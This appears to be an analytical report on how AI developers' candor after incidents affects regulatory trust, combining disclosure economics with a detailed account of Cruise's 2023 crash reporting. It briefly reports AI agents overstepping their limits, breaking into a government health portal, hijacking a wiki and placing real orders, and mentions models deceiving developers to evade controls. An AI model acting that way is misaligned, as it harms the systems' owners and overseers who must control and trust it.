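# Developer Candor After AI Incidents and Its Effect on Regulatory Trust

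## Candor, severity and regulatory trust: what the terms mean

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits its operator set. The company that developed the system usually holds most of the evidence about what happened, so regulators, lawmakers and the people affected rely heavily on what it tells them. Candor is how fully, accurately, promptly and willingly a company discloses an incident to those entitled to know about it.

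Some incidents that did little harm have still drawn harsh official responses, in which officials objected partly to the disclosure. An AI agent from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into an Australian government health statistics portal. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister condemned the company for its delay in reporting the breach and for the way it reported it, though his deputy called the data "not particularly sensitive" (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). How much of such a response comes from the harm, and how much from the way the company disclosed it?

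### Why regulators depend on the developer's account

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses an invented case to show how much an investigator's findings depend on access. A financial advice firm uses an AI agent (a model that can take actions through software) developed by another company. Over several weeks the agent steers clients toward a fraudulent product, then makes an unauthorized transaction. The developer has white-box access, which covers the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the training data and the records of its construction, so it can check whether someone poisoned that data. The advice firm has grey-box access, which covers logs, prompts and records of the agent's actions but not the model itself. An outside regulator typically has black-box access, which covers only the system's inputs and outputs.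 To learn why the agent behaved as it did, the regulator has to probe it from outside or build a stand-in model, and conclusions reached that way carry less weight as evidence.

Anything more requires the developer's help, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun found no standard procedure for giving it. The text the model was processing when it acted, and its intermediate calculations, exist only briefly, and companies rarely save them. Developers also update models without announcement, so a regulator who repeats a request a month later may be testing a different system. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) therefore recommends that developers keep a log of changes for each model version and tell investigators which version produced the incident.

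Lawsuits give some idea of what happens when a developer does not want to help. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) lists seven things that the developer's opponents tend to lack: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. The paper also describes how claimants have to justify a request for evidence when the justification often lies in the evidence itself. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of 24 proceedings where defendants or claimants sought the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA-matching program. A regulator with the legal power to demand documents is better placed than a private claimant, but it too has to know what to ask for.

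A regulator may not know that there is anything to ask about, because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also run systems that they have not released. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. Users and journalists will sooner or later notice some of a public product's failures, but the first outsider to notice an internal system's failure may be whoever the system has intruded on, if anyone notices at all.

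### Incidents, near misses and severity

Official definitions of an incident disagree about whether anyone has to be hurt. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the US agencies for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA) use a broad definition that does not require harm. They define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator imposed. It counts even if it affects no one outside the company. Actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking do not count, because the attacker instructed them.

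A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. If engineers discover that for a week an agent could have reached the open internet but never tried, that is a near miss. If the agent accessed the internet against its operator's rules but touched nothing of value, that is a mild incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, instead define a near miss as any event that could have caused harm but did not, and they treat near misses as one kind of incident.

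Legal definitions are mostly narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that the European Union's AI Act ties a "serious incident" to harm that has happened, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, is a partial exception. Three of its four categories of "critical safety incident" require harm, but the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if no one has been harmed yet.

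These differences matter for candor because they let a company be accurate without being helpful. A company can truthfully say "We have reported every serious incident" under the European definition without disclosing a dozen boundary crossings. OpenAI pointed to this gap in September 2026. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, the company conceded that it had to expand its disclosure practices and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning AI behavior that departs from its developer's intentions.

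Severity is the harm an incident caused or plainly risked, judged without regard to how the company disclosed it. In ordinary speech, people call an incident "serious" partly because of the cover-up, but that mixes severity with candor, and this report compares the two. There is no agreed scale for severity yet. NIST, NSA and CISA leave severity scores for future work, and Sidhu and colleagues found no standard classification shared across companies or countries.

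### The four parts of candor

Candor can be divided into four parts that an outsider can observe, at least in retrospect: completeness, initiative, speed and channel. A company can do well on one and badly on another. For example, it might tell a regulator about an incident within hours but leave out the worst fact, or send an exhaustive account three months late.

A complete report contains every fact that would matter to its reader. Joseph Hoefer, a commentator on technology policy, gives a fair list of these facts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026): what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew at the time and which safeguards fell short. He adds that such a list is as useful to a prosecutor or plaintiff as to a safety engineer, which is one reason companies shorten it. An omission leaves a material fact out of an otherwise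 true report, so the report can mislead even if every sentence is accurate. "We do not yet know whether the agent copied any files" is not an omission if the company really does not know. Completeness is also the hardest part of candor to judge when a report arrives, since a regulator can measure what is missing only once it has another source.

Initiative is whether a company makes a self-report, meaning that it discloses an incident before a regulator, journalist or outside researcher has found it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed that its agents had hijacked a German wiki only after Reuters had published the story, so the confirmation was not a self-report, regardless of how much it disclosed. A company can also appear more forthcoming than it was, for example if it learns on Monday that a newspaper will publish the story on Wednesday and calls its regulator on Tuesday.

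Speed is how long a company takes to tell others once it knows something. Channel is whom it tells and by what route. NIST, NSA and CISA list three separate acts: coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. A company that does one must still do the others. If it publishes a frank blog post before it calls the agency whose server its model entered, it leaves the agency to learn about its own security failure from the news. The route matters too, because a phone call reaches a responsible official at once, while a message to a general inbox may sit unread for days.

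Reporting early conflicts with reporting fully, because an early report has little detail and a full one takes weeks of work on the logs. A company can ease the conflict by reporting early, marking what it does not know and sending corrections, but it then has to put its first mistakes on the record.

### Five dates

How long a company took depends on the start and end dates used. Hoefer finds at least three different time periods being measured in a single episode. Five dates cover most disputes, and an invented case shows how they differ. In it, a developer is testing a purchasing agent in a simulated shop, and the agent reaches a real medical supplier's website and places orders there.

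| Date | Meaning | Invented case | Days since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The AI system acts | 1 March: the agent places the orders | – |
| Detection | The company first notices the incident | 3 March: a monitor flags unexpected network traffic | 2 |
| Attribution | The company establishes that its own system was responsible | 28 April: engineers match the orders to one test run | 56 |
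| Notification | The company tells the affected party or a regulator | 29 April: it telephones the supplier | 1 |
| Publication | The public learns of it | 20 June: the company posts an account | 52 |

This company detected the problem quickly and called the supplier within a day of confirming that its agent was responsible for the orders. But 56 days passed between the first warning and that call. Three engineers may have worked on the logs throughout, in which case the delay reflects a hard technical problem. Alternatively, the alert may have sat in a queue, or a lawyer may have asked the engineers to put off writing down a conclusion. A regulator cannot tell which happened from the dates alone.

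If detection had instead come on 25 April and notification on the same date as before, the supplier would still have waited 59 days, but the fault would lie in the company's ability to detect the problem rather than its willingness to disclose it. Strictly, only the time after detection bears on candor. But a company that has reason to fear what its monitors would find can decline to build good ones, so a regulator may reasonably hold slow detection against it. Better monitors would still miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

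The dates can also fall in a different order. A journalist can report the incident before the company has notified anyone, and a victim may notice the damage well before the developer does.

### What regulatory trust looks like

Regulatory trust is a regulator's willingness to rely on a company's own account when deciding what the company may do. Outsiders have to infer it from what the regulator does. A regulator with high trust accepts a report without checking it. One with a little less trust asks for the logs, interviews staff or sends its own engineers. A subpoena goes further, since it compels the company to hand over documents and the company no longer decides alone what is relevant. The regulator may also suspend a permit, as California did with the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023. Prosecutors may bring charges, and officials may seek a new law requiring what they had left to the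 company's judgment.

These steps form only a rough scale. Charges punish past conduct and may be weak evidence of whether officials would believe the company's next report, and a new law binds candid companies along with evasive ones. Different officials also control different steps. A vehicle department can pull a permit but cannot prosecute, and a minister with no power over a foreign company may be able to do little except criticize it publicly and propose a bill.

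Even the mild responses need careful interpretation. An office with four employees may accept reports unchecked because it has no one to check them. Inspection need not signal distrust either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) bases its advice to the state on the maxim "trust but verify", under which officials would routinely verify safety claims. A regulator reveals trust or its loss when it departs from its usual practice, as when it checks one company harder than it checks others after comparable events.

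Public trust, by contrast, is the willingness of people at large to believe a company or use its products, and it shows up in polls and customer numbers. A confidential report to a regulator can raise regulatory trust without affecting public trust, because the public never hears of it. Public anger can also push officials to take a step they would not have taken based on their own confidence in the company.

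### Separating candor from severity

Comparing how often harsh responses followed incidents where the company was more or less open would be misleading, because an incident's severity affects both the company's candor and the response. A severe incident attracts more scrutiny whatever the company says about it, and it gives the company more reason to conceal what happened.

In a hypothetical set of 200 incidents, half are severe. Companies conceal 60 of the severe incidents and 20 of the minor ones, all of which later become public. Officials disregard whether a company disclosed the incident, and respond harshly to 80% of severe incidents and 20% of minor ones. Of the 80 concealed incidents, 52 (48 severe and 4 minor) meet a harsh response, or 65%. Of the 120 disclosed incidents, 48 (32 severe and 16 minor) do, or 40%. Concealment therefore appears to raise the rate of harsh responses by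 25 percentage points, even though it has no effect. The difference disappears when only severe incidents are compared, because the rate is 80% in both groups.

Records of real incidents have other defects. Every known case of concealment is one that failed, so these cases make hiding an incident look riskier than it is. Severity can also affect candor. A company whose system has injured someone in a busy street may come forward because it cannot hope to keep the incident quiet. Finally, officials often learn how severe an incident was from the developer, so a full report can make it look worse than a comparable incident about which another company said little.

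Two kinds of comparison help. The first compares incidents that caused similar harm but were disclosed differently, ideally to the same regulator. Similarity is hard to judge because there is no agreed scale, or even an agreed way to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list whether a recurring failure is one incident or many as an open problem. The second follows a single company through several incidents that it disclosed in different ways, which holds its size, its lawyers and much of its reputation roughly steady. But these incidents are not independent, because officials who handle the later ones remember the earlier ones.

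Politics varies as well. According to Hoefer, a White House task force declared in October 2026 that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately, so a company that disclosed that month after a two-month delay faced a less patient government than it would have in spring. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the OpenAI case strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law. A company's record can also completely hide the effect of candor. A company with a history of withholding facts may send a full and prompt report and still receive a subpoena. Someone who saw only those two events would conclude that honesty had not helped the company, but without the report the regulator might have moved straight to action against its permit.

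## Why a regulator reacts to concealment apart from the harm

A regulator that catches a company hiding a minor incident learns about the company as well as the incident. The information about the company may matter more, because the regulator also relies on that company's other reports. Economists worked out most of the reasoning decades ago, in papers about salesmen, share prices and pollution. A later section covers experiments and enforcement data that show how far real companies and officials follow this reasoning.

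### One omission and the company's other reports

Suppose a regulator oversees 100 companies, each of which has filed a report. Twenty of them hide facts when it suits them. Material omissions appear in 16 of the hiders' 20 reports and in 8 of the 80 reports from honest companies, which make mistakes too. If the regulator finds a material omission in a report, the probability that a hider wrote it rises from one in five to 16 out of 24, or two thirds.

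The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which gives how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. The odds that the company is a hider start at 1 to 4. Omissions are eight times as common among hiders as among honest companies, so the regulator multiplies the odds by eight, called the likelihood ratio, and gets 2 to 1. The economist Paul Milgrom proved in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that likelihood ratios determine which of two pieces of evidence is more favorable, whatever the observer believed beforehand. This is useful here because there are only a few frontier developers, and nobody knows what share of them hide facts. A regulator that starts with a 5% suspicion ends at 30%, and one that starts at 50% ends at 89%, so both trust the company less than before, though they still disagree.

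The regulator should then look again at reports it has already accepted. Before it found the omission, it would have put the chance of an omission in any one of them at 24%. Now it should put the chance at 57%, regardless of how much harm the incident caused. If the company has filed nine other reports, the regulator should expect about five of them, rather than two, to be missing something material.

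The result depends heavily on the rate of honest error. If honest companies leave material facts out of 40% of their reports, which is plausible when they have only hours to write them, one omission raises the probability that a company is a hider to just one third. A regulator that demands very early reports should therefore treat omissions as weaker evidence of concealment. It can also check whether the errors consistently favor the company, since honest mistakes should sometimes make a company look worse than it was. If honest mistakes are as likely to hurt the company as to help it, the chance that all five of five mistakes help it is 1 in 32. An internal message showing that the company knew the missing fact would be even stronger evidence.

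Trust can recover by the same arithmetic. Hiders file complete reports 20% of the time and honest companies 90% of the time, so one complete report after the omission lowers the probability that the company is a hider from 67% to 31%, and another lowers it to 9%. But this works only for reports that the regulator has checked, because a successful concealment looks exactly like a complete report. If the agency has nobody to check reports, a company that has become honest may wait a long time to regain trust.

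### Silence as bad news

Missing facts also affect how a regulator judges the incident itself. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a merchant selling boxes that hold between zero and 100 apples. The merchant knows the number in each box and cannot lie, because buyers can easily count the apples afterwards. If the merchant says that a box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a merchant with seven would have said so and charged more. If the merchant says nothing, buyers should assume that the box is empty, so the merchant gains nothing by withholding the number.

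Economists call this "unraveling" because companies give up silence in stages, starting with those that have the best news. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, an observer will assume an average of 2.9 for everyone else, so students between 2.9 and 3.8 do better to reveal theirs too. The assumed average for the rest then drops to 2.45, which gives another group reason to reveal their grades. This continues until only the weakest student has nothing to gain by doing so.

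Milgrom reached the same result with what he called a persuasion game, in which an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. One of his examples is a firm and its regulator. The firm can withhold data but cannot falsify it, and the regulator can tell when something is missing. The regulator's best policy is then "extreme skepticism", assuming that any withheld fact is very unfavorable, and the firm's best reply is to disclose everything.

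Suppose an AI agent had access to 100 patient records, and the regulator knows that the developer's logs record how many it opened. If the developer says "no more than 60", the regulator should assume 60. If the developer says nothing, the regulator should assume 100. A developer whose agent opened three records, but who stays silent on its lawyers' advice, will then face the response appropriate to 100. That response is proportionate to the harm the regulator had reason to infer, though to the developer it looks far out of proportion to the actual harm. Once the logs come out and show three records, the regulator no longer has this reason to be harsh, but it still doubts the company's other reports.

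Both economists saw limits to the result. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only a few of the available facts. The seller reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer can conclude only that the unreported facts are no more favorable than the least favorable one reported. A regulator with a small staff may be in a similar position when it receives a long report. Grossman argued that a law requiring disclosure is unnecessary where disclosure costs nothing, and that a very broad duty can do damage because companies that fear lawsuits bury the material facts under irrelevant ones. But he thought such a duty could help buyers who don't know what to ask. Regulators often don't know what to ask about systems that a developer has never released. Grossman also urged "extreme caution" about his policy conclusion because the theorem fails when disclosure is costly.

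### Incidents the company may not have noticed

Unraveling depends on the regulator knowing that the company has something to disclose. Milgrom acknowledged that his proof requires the buyer to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he did not explore the case where the buyer cannot.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt the business itself. In its best-known model, a manager may have no information and cannot prove it, so outsiders who hear nothing cannot tell an uninformed manager from one with bad news. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) describes this result as pooling, in which sellers with bad news hide among sellers who have no news.

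The patient records example shows how much a developer can hide this way. Suppose that every number of opened records from zero to 100 is equally likely, that the developer wants the regulator's estimate to be as low as possible, and that the regulator does not know whether the logging worked. In Smith's version of the model, a developer with logs then stays silent if the number of opened records is above a certain cutoff. A regulator who hears nothing should assume that the number equals that cutoff.

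| Chance that the developer has logs | Developer stays silent if the agent opened more than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100 records (it always discloses) |
| 90% | 76 records |
| 50% | 59 records |
| 10% | 51 records |

In the last row, the regulator's estimate is barely above 50, which it would have guessed with no information. A developer whose agent opened all 100 records therefore gains most from silence when the regulator thinks the developer probably noticed nothing.

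This is normal for incidents that nobody outside the company has noticed. A regulator that hears nothing from a developer for six months cannot assume the developer is hiding something, because in most cases there was no incident or the developer missed it. Under the model, a company also has a reason to neglect its monitoring besides fear of what it would find, because poor monitoring makes its silence easier to believe. A regulator that knows a company keeps good logs can be much more skeptical when the company reports nothing.

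Partial evidence creates a similar problem. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) considers a trader whose record begins on a date outsiders do not know. The trader can drop the months with poor returns and present the rest as the whole record. A developer could likewise hand over logs from March onward and let the regulator assume that logging began in March. In the model, the receiver discounts evidence from an honest sender less than evidence from other senders.

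A company that has relied on this ambiguity can later show that it knew. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Kwon, 1988) describes managers who speak up only after investors have learned the bad news elsewhere, to show that things are not as bad as people fear. Doing so reveals that they had the information all along. Suppose a newspaper reports that an agent opened 90 patient records, and the developer produces its logs the next morning to prove that the number was 40. The correction is accurate and reassuring about the harm, but it also suggests that the developer already knew. The regulator can then redo the Bayesian calculation, treating the earlier silence as an omission.

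Disclosure costs also stop unraveling before it is complete, according to the literature summary in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026). If disclosure costs our developer as much as ten extra records on the regulator's estimate would, it will stay silent whenever the agent opened more than 80 records, even if everyone knows that it has logs. The regulator may not know what disclosure would cost, either. A company facing a large lawsuit might keep quiet about a mild incident. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models costs that only the sender knows. In the model, senders disclose more when costs are lower or the facts at stake are more uncertain, and costs need not prevent full disclosure, especially when extreme outcomes are relatively common. Extreme outcomes may well be relatively common in AI incidents. If silence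 could mean a catastrophe, even a company that fears a lawsuit has reason to say that none occurred.

### What concealment has to cost

A regulator also has a reason to punish concealment regardless of what it infers from the concealment. If hiding an incident costs a company no more than reporting it, companies will hide incidents. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out how much larger the penalty for hiding has to be. In its model, anyone who reports a harmful act pays r for certain, while anyone who stays silent pays s only if the authority finds out, which happens with probability q. A company that cares only about its average cost will report if r is at most q times s.

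Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company $1 million and that concealment has a 30% chance of being discovered. If discovery costs the company $2 million, the expected cost of concealment is $600,000, so the company says nothing. Discovery would have to cost more than about $3.33 million for reporting to be cheaper.

| Chance that concealment comes to light | Least that concealment must cost if reporting costs $1 million | Most that reporting can cost if concealment costs $5 million |
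|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1.11 million | $4.5 million |
| 30% | $3.33 million | $1.5 million |
| 5% | $20 million | $250,000 |
| 1% | $100 million | $50,000 |

A regulator can raise penalties only so far, because the law usually caps them and a company can pay only what it has. When concealment is rarely discovered, the regulator must instead lower the penalty for companies that report. The discount needed is s(1 − q), where s is the full penalty and q is the chance of discovery. This is 70% of the full penalty when the chance of discovery is 30%, and 95% when it is 5%.

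In the model, this lenience does not weaken deterrence, because a company deciding whether to take a risk now faces a certain penalty equal to the expected penalty it faced before, q times s. The regulator saves money because it need not investigate companies that come forward. If 40 of 100 companies have had incidents and the regulator inspects 30% of those that have reported nothing, at $100,000 each, inspections cost $3 million when nobody reports and $1.8 million when all 40 do. Early reports can also limit the damage, as when a company discloses a toxic spill in time for others to contain it.

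The penalty reduction should depend on when the company comes forward. Kaplow and Shavell would give a large reduction to someone who confesses while the police have little evidence and a small one to someone who confesses once they have plenty. By that logic, a developer that calls its regulator the day before a newspaper runs the story should get almost no reduction.

Fines are only part of r and s. Reporting can expose a company to lawsuits even if the regulator doesn't fine it, and concealment can lead to years of inspections by a regulator that no longer trusts the company's reports, so the loss of trust also deters concealment. If those inspections would cost the company $3 million, a $400,000 fine for concealment would be enough to make reporting worthwhile in the example with a 30% chance of discovery.

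A crash on a public street is also much more likely to be discovered than a failure inside a developer's own network. A company that decides what to report based on the chance of discovery will report the crash and hide the internal failure, even if the internal failure was more dangerous.

Raising penalties by too little may reduce disclosure. In Dye's 2015 model, a seller who hides bad news and gets caught owes the buyer damages proportional to the overpayment. Over a wide range of values, higher damages make the seller disclose less often. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset when the seller has said nothing about it, so the seller gains more by staying silent. The result holds only while expected damages stay below the overpayment. It also depends on the damages going to the buyers, so it applies better to investor lawsuits than to government fines.

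Kaplow and Shavell then extended their model to acts that cause different amounts of harm, and this version bears most directly on minor incidents. People who report truthfully pay a penalty that rises with the harm, up to a ceiling. People who report falsely pay the maximum, regardless of the harm they caused. In the model, the maximum is high enough that nobody lies, so it costs society nothing, and it allows the authority to carry out fewer inspections. Most of the remaining inspections are of people who reported no harm.

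Real investigators make mistakes. The model implies that if every guilty party reports, the only people the authority punishes for false reporting are innocent ones it has wrongly found guilty. A developer that failed to notice an incident is in a similar position, because it had nothing to report and may be unable to prove that it didn't know. Kaplow and Shavell accept that lower penalties may be best when errors occur and people dislike risk. A maximum penalty for silence is much easier to defend when the regulator can show that the company knew about the incident.

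### Persuasion first, penalties later

Regulators deal with the same companies for years, unlike the authority in Kaplow and Shavell's model, which sets its penalties in advance and has no history with the people it polices. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that a regulator should adjust its methods to how each company behaves. They arranged its options as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal charges, license suspension and, at the top, license revocation. The regulator starts at the base with nearly every company, moves up when a company exploits its goodwill, and moves back down when the company reforms.

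A regulator has practical reasons to start gently. Many companies follow rules partly out of a sense of responsibility, which a regulator can destroy by treating them as suspects. Persuasion also takes few resources, but it works better when the company knows that the regulator can take harsher action.

On this view, a regulator should escalate in response to a company's conduct, and an omission is conduct that warrants it. The earlier figures show how one omission can be enough. Suppose that checking a report costs the regulator $100,000 and an uncaught omission costs the public $250,000. Checking is worthwhile once the chance of an omission exceeds 40%. Finding the first omission raises the regulator's estimate of that chance from 24% to 57%, so it goes from accepting the company's reports to checking every one, even though the harm from a typical incident hasn't changed.

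Companies can abuse this approach because officials can observe a frank manner more easily than a safe product. A company can return calls quickly and apologize well whether or not it is hiding something. If 90% of honest companies and 80% of those hiding something behave this way, a regulator who sees a 20% chance of concealment should lower that estimate only to 18%. An official who enjoys dealing with the company may well lower it further.

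Real candor shows only that the regulator can believe the company. A developer might report ten dangerous failures promptly and in full, then release another system with the same fault. An official who takes cooperation as a sign of good character could leave that developer at the base of the enforcement pyramid while people get hurt. Kaplow and Shavell's scheme offers some protection, since companies that report still pay for each incident, and generally pay more for worse ones. But it deters the most harmful acts less than would be ideal. It is probably better for regulators to judge a company's honesty separately from the danger its systems pose. A regulator can believe a report without checking it and order the system offline based on that report.

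Officials also have interests of their own. An agency that a company has misled in public needs to repair its reputation, so it may punish an omission reported in the newspapers more heavily than a worse one known only to its staff. An agency that depends on a company for data, or whose staff hope to work there one day, may keep trying to persuade the company long after this has stopped working. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed guarding against this danger by giving public interest groups access to the regulator's information and a seat in its negotiations with companies.

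It is harder to stop a regulator from breaking a promise of lenience. Before a report arrives, the regulator wants companies to expect lenience. Afterwards it holds a signed account of the failure, and a harsh penalty may be popular. Companies can foresee this, so the r in their calculation is the cost they expect, not the one officials have announced. If a company sees a one in four chance that a promised $1 million penalty will turn into $5 million, reporting costs it $2 million on average. With a 30% chance of discovery, concealment would then have to cost more than $6.67 million when discovered, instead of $3.33 million, for reporting to be cheaper. Legislators can make the promise more believable with a safe harbor, which limits by law what officials may do with a report made in good faith.

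## Leaving out facts: Cruise in 2023 and other driverless-car crashes

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), began contacting government officials on its own initiative about three hours after the worst crash in its history. But it left out the one part of the crash that its own software had caused, and over the next 13 months four government bodies penalized it partly or wholly for that omission.

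At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was, and dragged her about 20 feet at roughly 7 miles per hour. She went to hospital with life-threatening injuries, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Cruise admits to filing false report to sway federal probe*.

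### What Cruise knew by morning

Much of what outsiders know about the next three weeks comes from an investigation that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and made public. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents.

The first news stories blamed the Cruise car for the whole crash and did not mention the Nissan. Within minutes, Cruise had a 14-second clip that proved the stories wrong, and its staff spent the night trying to correct them. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise leader knew that night about the dragging, although a contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood along the car's path.

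At 3:45 a.m. an engineer wrote in a chat channel with 77 colleagues that the car had driven on for another one or two car lengths after stopping. Someone asked whether the pedestrian was under the car at the time, and the engineer replied that he believed so. At 6:28 a.m. staff received a link to a 45-second video showing the dragging. Leaders discussed the dragging at two meetings before 8 a.m., and more than 100 employees had heard about it before Cruise briefed its first regulator.

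### What each regulator heard and saw

Cruise planned to play the 45-second video at the briefings on 3 October and wait for questions. Employees described this as letting the video speak for itself.

Cruise briefed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, at 10:30 a.m. In a preparatory meeting, a Cruise lawyer had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team had drafted an answer in case anyone asked about it. They chose to show the full video so that nobody could accuse them of "hiding the ball". But the engineer presenting it was working from home on a poor connection, and the picture kept freezing or going blank. He paused the video after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The engineer also agreed with NHTSA staff that a car should not move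 with a pedestrian underneath it. He was probably talking about the rescue, but three weeks later his colleagues worried that he had left the impression that the car never moved.

Afterwards another Cruise lawyer told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again, and predicted that NHTSA would have questions once it received the file. Cruise uploaded the file at 1:40 p.m., about 16 hours after the crash. An NHTSA official later told Cruise that the agency had learned of the dragging only from that upload.

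The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, met Cruise at 11:30 a.m. The same engineer played a video, again with connection problems, and again nobody mentioned the dragging. DMV officials remember footage that ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise employees who attended told Quinn Emanuel that Cruise had shown the DMV the full version, though some could not say whether it had played to the end. A forensic search of the engineer's computer did not resolve how much of the video the DMV was shown. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, and on 10 October it asked Cruise for complete footage.

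Cruise responded three days later with a nine-minute compilation that left out the camera angles with the clearest view of the impact and the dragging. It uploaded the 45-second video later that day, after officials insisted. On 16 October, state officials told Cruise that it had misled them and that it had a duty to volunteer such facts. One highway patrol official said they felt "punked", according to a Cruise executive's message that evening.

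The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, got a phone call from Cruise at about 12:30 p.m. on 3 October. Ashlyn Kong, the commission analyst who took the call, swore in *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* (2023) that Cruise's representative told her the car had stopped immediately and did not offer her any video. The representative told Quinn Emanuel that he had offered the video and she had declined. Two internal messages from before the dispute support him, but there is no recording. On 5 October the commission asked for information in writing by 19 October, and Cruise took all 14 days. Its answer described the car pulling over but did not mention that a woman was underneath, although the attached video showed it.

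Cruise's last meeting of 3 October, at 3:30 p.m., was with San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department, and this time the connection did not drop. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and the engineer replayed the video as many as half a dozen times. When an official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, Cruise said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees in the meeting had never seen the video before, and both immediately noticed the second movement, which one described as "a jolt of lightning".

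The city meeting is a useful comparison because it involved the same crash, video and engineer as the other briefings. It suggests that a silent video could have informed the other officials if it had played properly, so Cruise's plan was careless rather than absurd. But at least one of the lawyers involved knew by about 11 a.m. that the plan had failed with NHTSA. Nobody changed it for the DMV briefing half an hour later or called either agency that afternoon to supply the missing information. Although a bad connection explains why officials missed the dragging that morning, it doesn't explain why the DMV still had no complete video from Cruise ten days later.

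Cruise was also unlikely to keep the fact from one agency for long while showing it to others. On 5 October a Forbes reporter told Cruise that the president of the city's Board of Supervisors had described the dragging to him, and Forbes published the story the next day.

### Press statements and written reports

Cruise was less open with journalists than with officials. Its first public statement, at 12:53 a.m. on 3 October, left out the dragging because its writers did not know about it. Its press team also prepared a line for reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the pedestrian. By 7 a.m. senior leaders knew this line was wrong. They decided to keep the original statement, partly because they thought editing it would hurt their credibility. An employee summed up the leaders' position as not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner". Well into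 the afternoon, press staff kept giving reporters the false line and showing them a video that stopped at the point of impact, and several outlets printed the claim. When the Forbes reporter asked about the dragging two days later, Cruise chose not to answer.

Cruise first described the dragging publicly in a blog post on 24 October, 22 days after the crash and 21 minutes after the DMV announced that it was suspending the company's permits.

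The written reports to NHTSA did Cruise the most legal damage. Under a 2021 order, operators of automated vehicles must report certain crashes within a day and update the report on the tenth day. The form calls for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise left the drafting to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging. He sent the draft to two lawyers who had prepared for or attended that morning's NHTSA briefing. The lawyers and a press officer had the chance to correct it, and someone changed "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, but nobody raised the dragging. Cruise filed the report without mentioning the dragging at 2:37 p.m., about an hour after sending NHTSA the video that showed it.

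For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for any updates on the incident, particularly on the pedestrian. One replied that there were none, meaning only that he had no news of her medical condition. The paralegal thought he was answering both questions and filed the same account again without a lawyer's review. No written report mentioned the dragging until 3 November, after GM had urged Cruise to include it. One of Cruise's lawyers still argued that this was unnecessary because a forthcoming recall notice would cover it.

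The omission from the written report hid little from NHTSA's investigators, who already had the video. It still mattered because the form is the official record, and NHTSA receives reports on too many crashes to watch every video and check that the operator's description is complete.

### The sanctions and their grounds

On 24 October the DMV suspended both of Cruise's permits for running cars with nobody at the wheel, giving one safety ground and one disclosure ground for each. In its *Order of Suspension* for commercial service, the California DMV (2023) determined that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In a parallel order on driverless testing, the California DMV (2023) cited an immediate danger to people on public roads and found that the omission was itself an unreasonable risk to the public, because it kept officials from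 judging the cars' safety in time. A regulator that depends on a company's account can't easily separate safety from disclosure, since it can't tell whether a car is safe if the account is incomplete.

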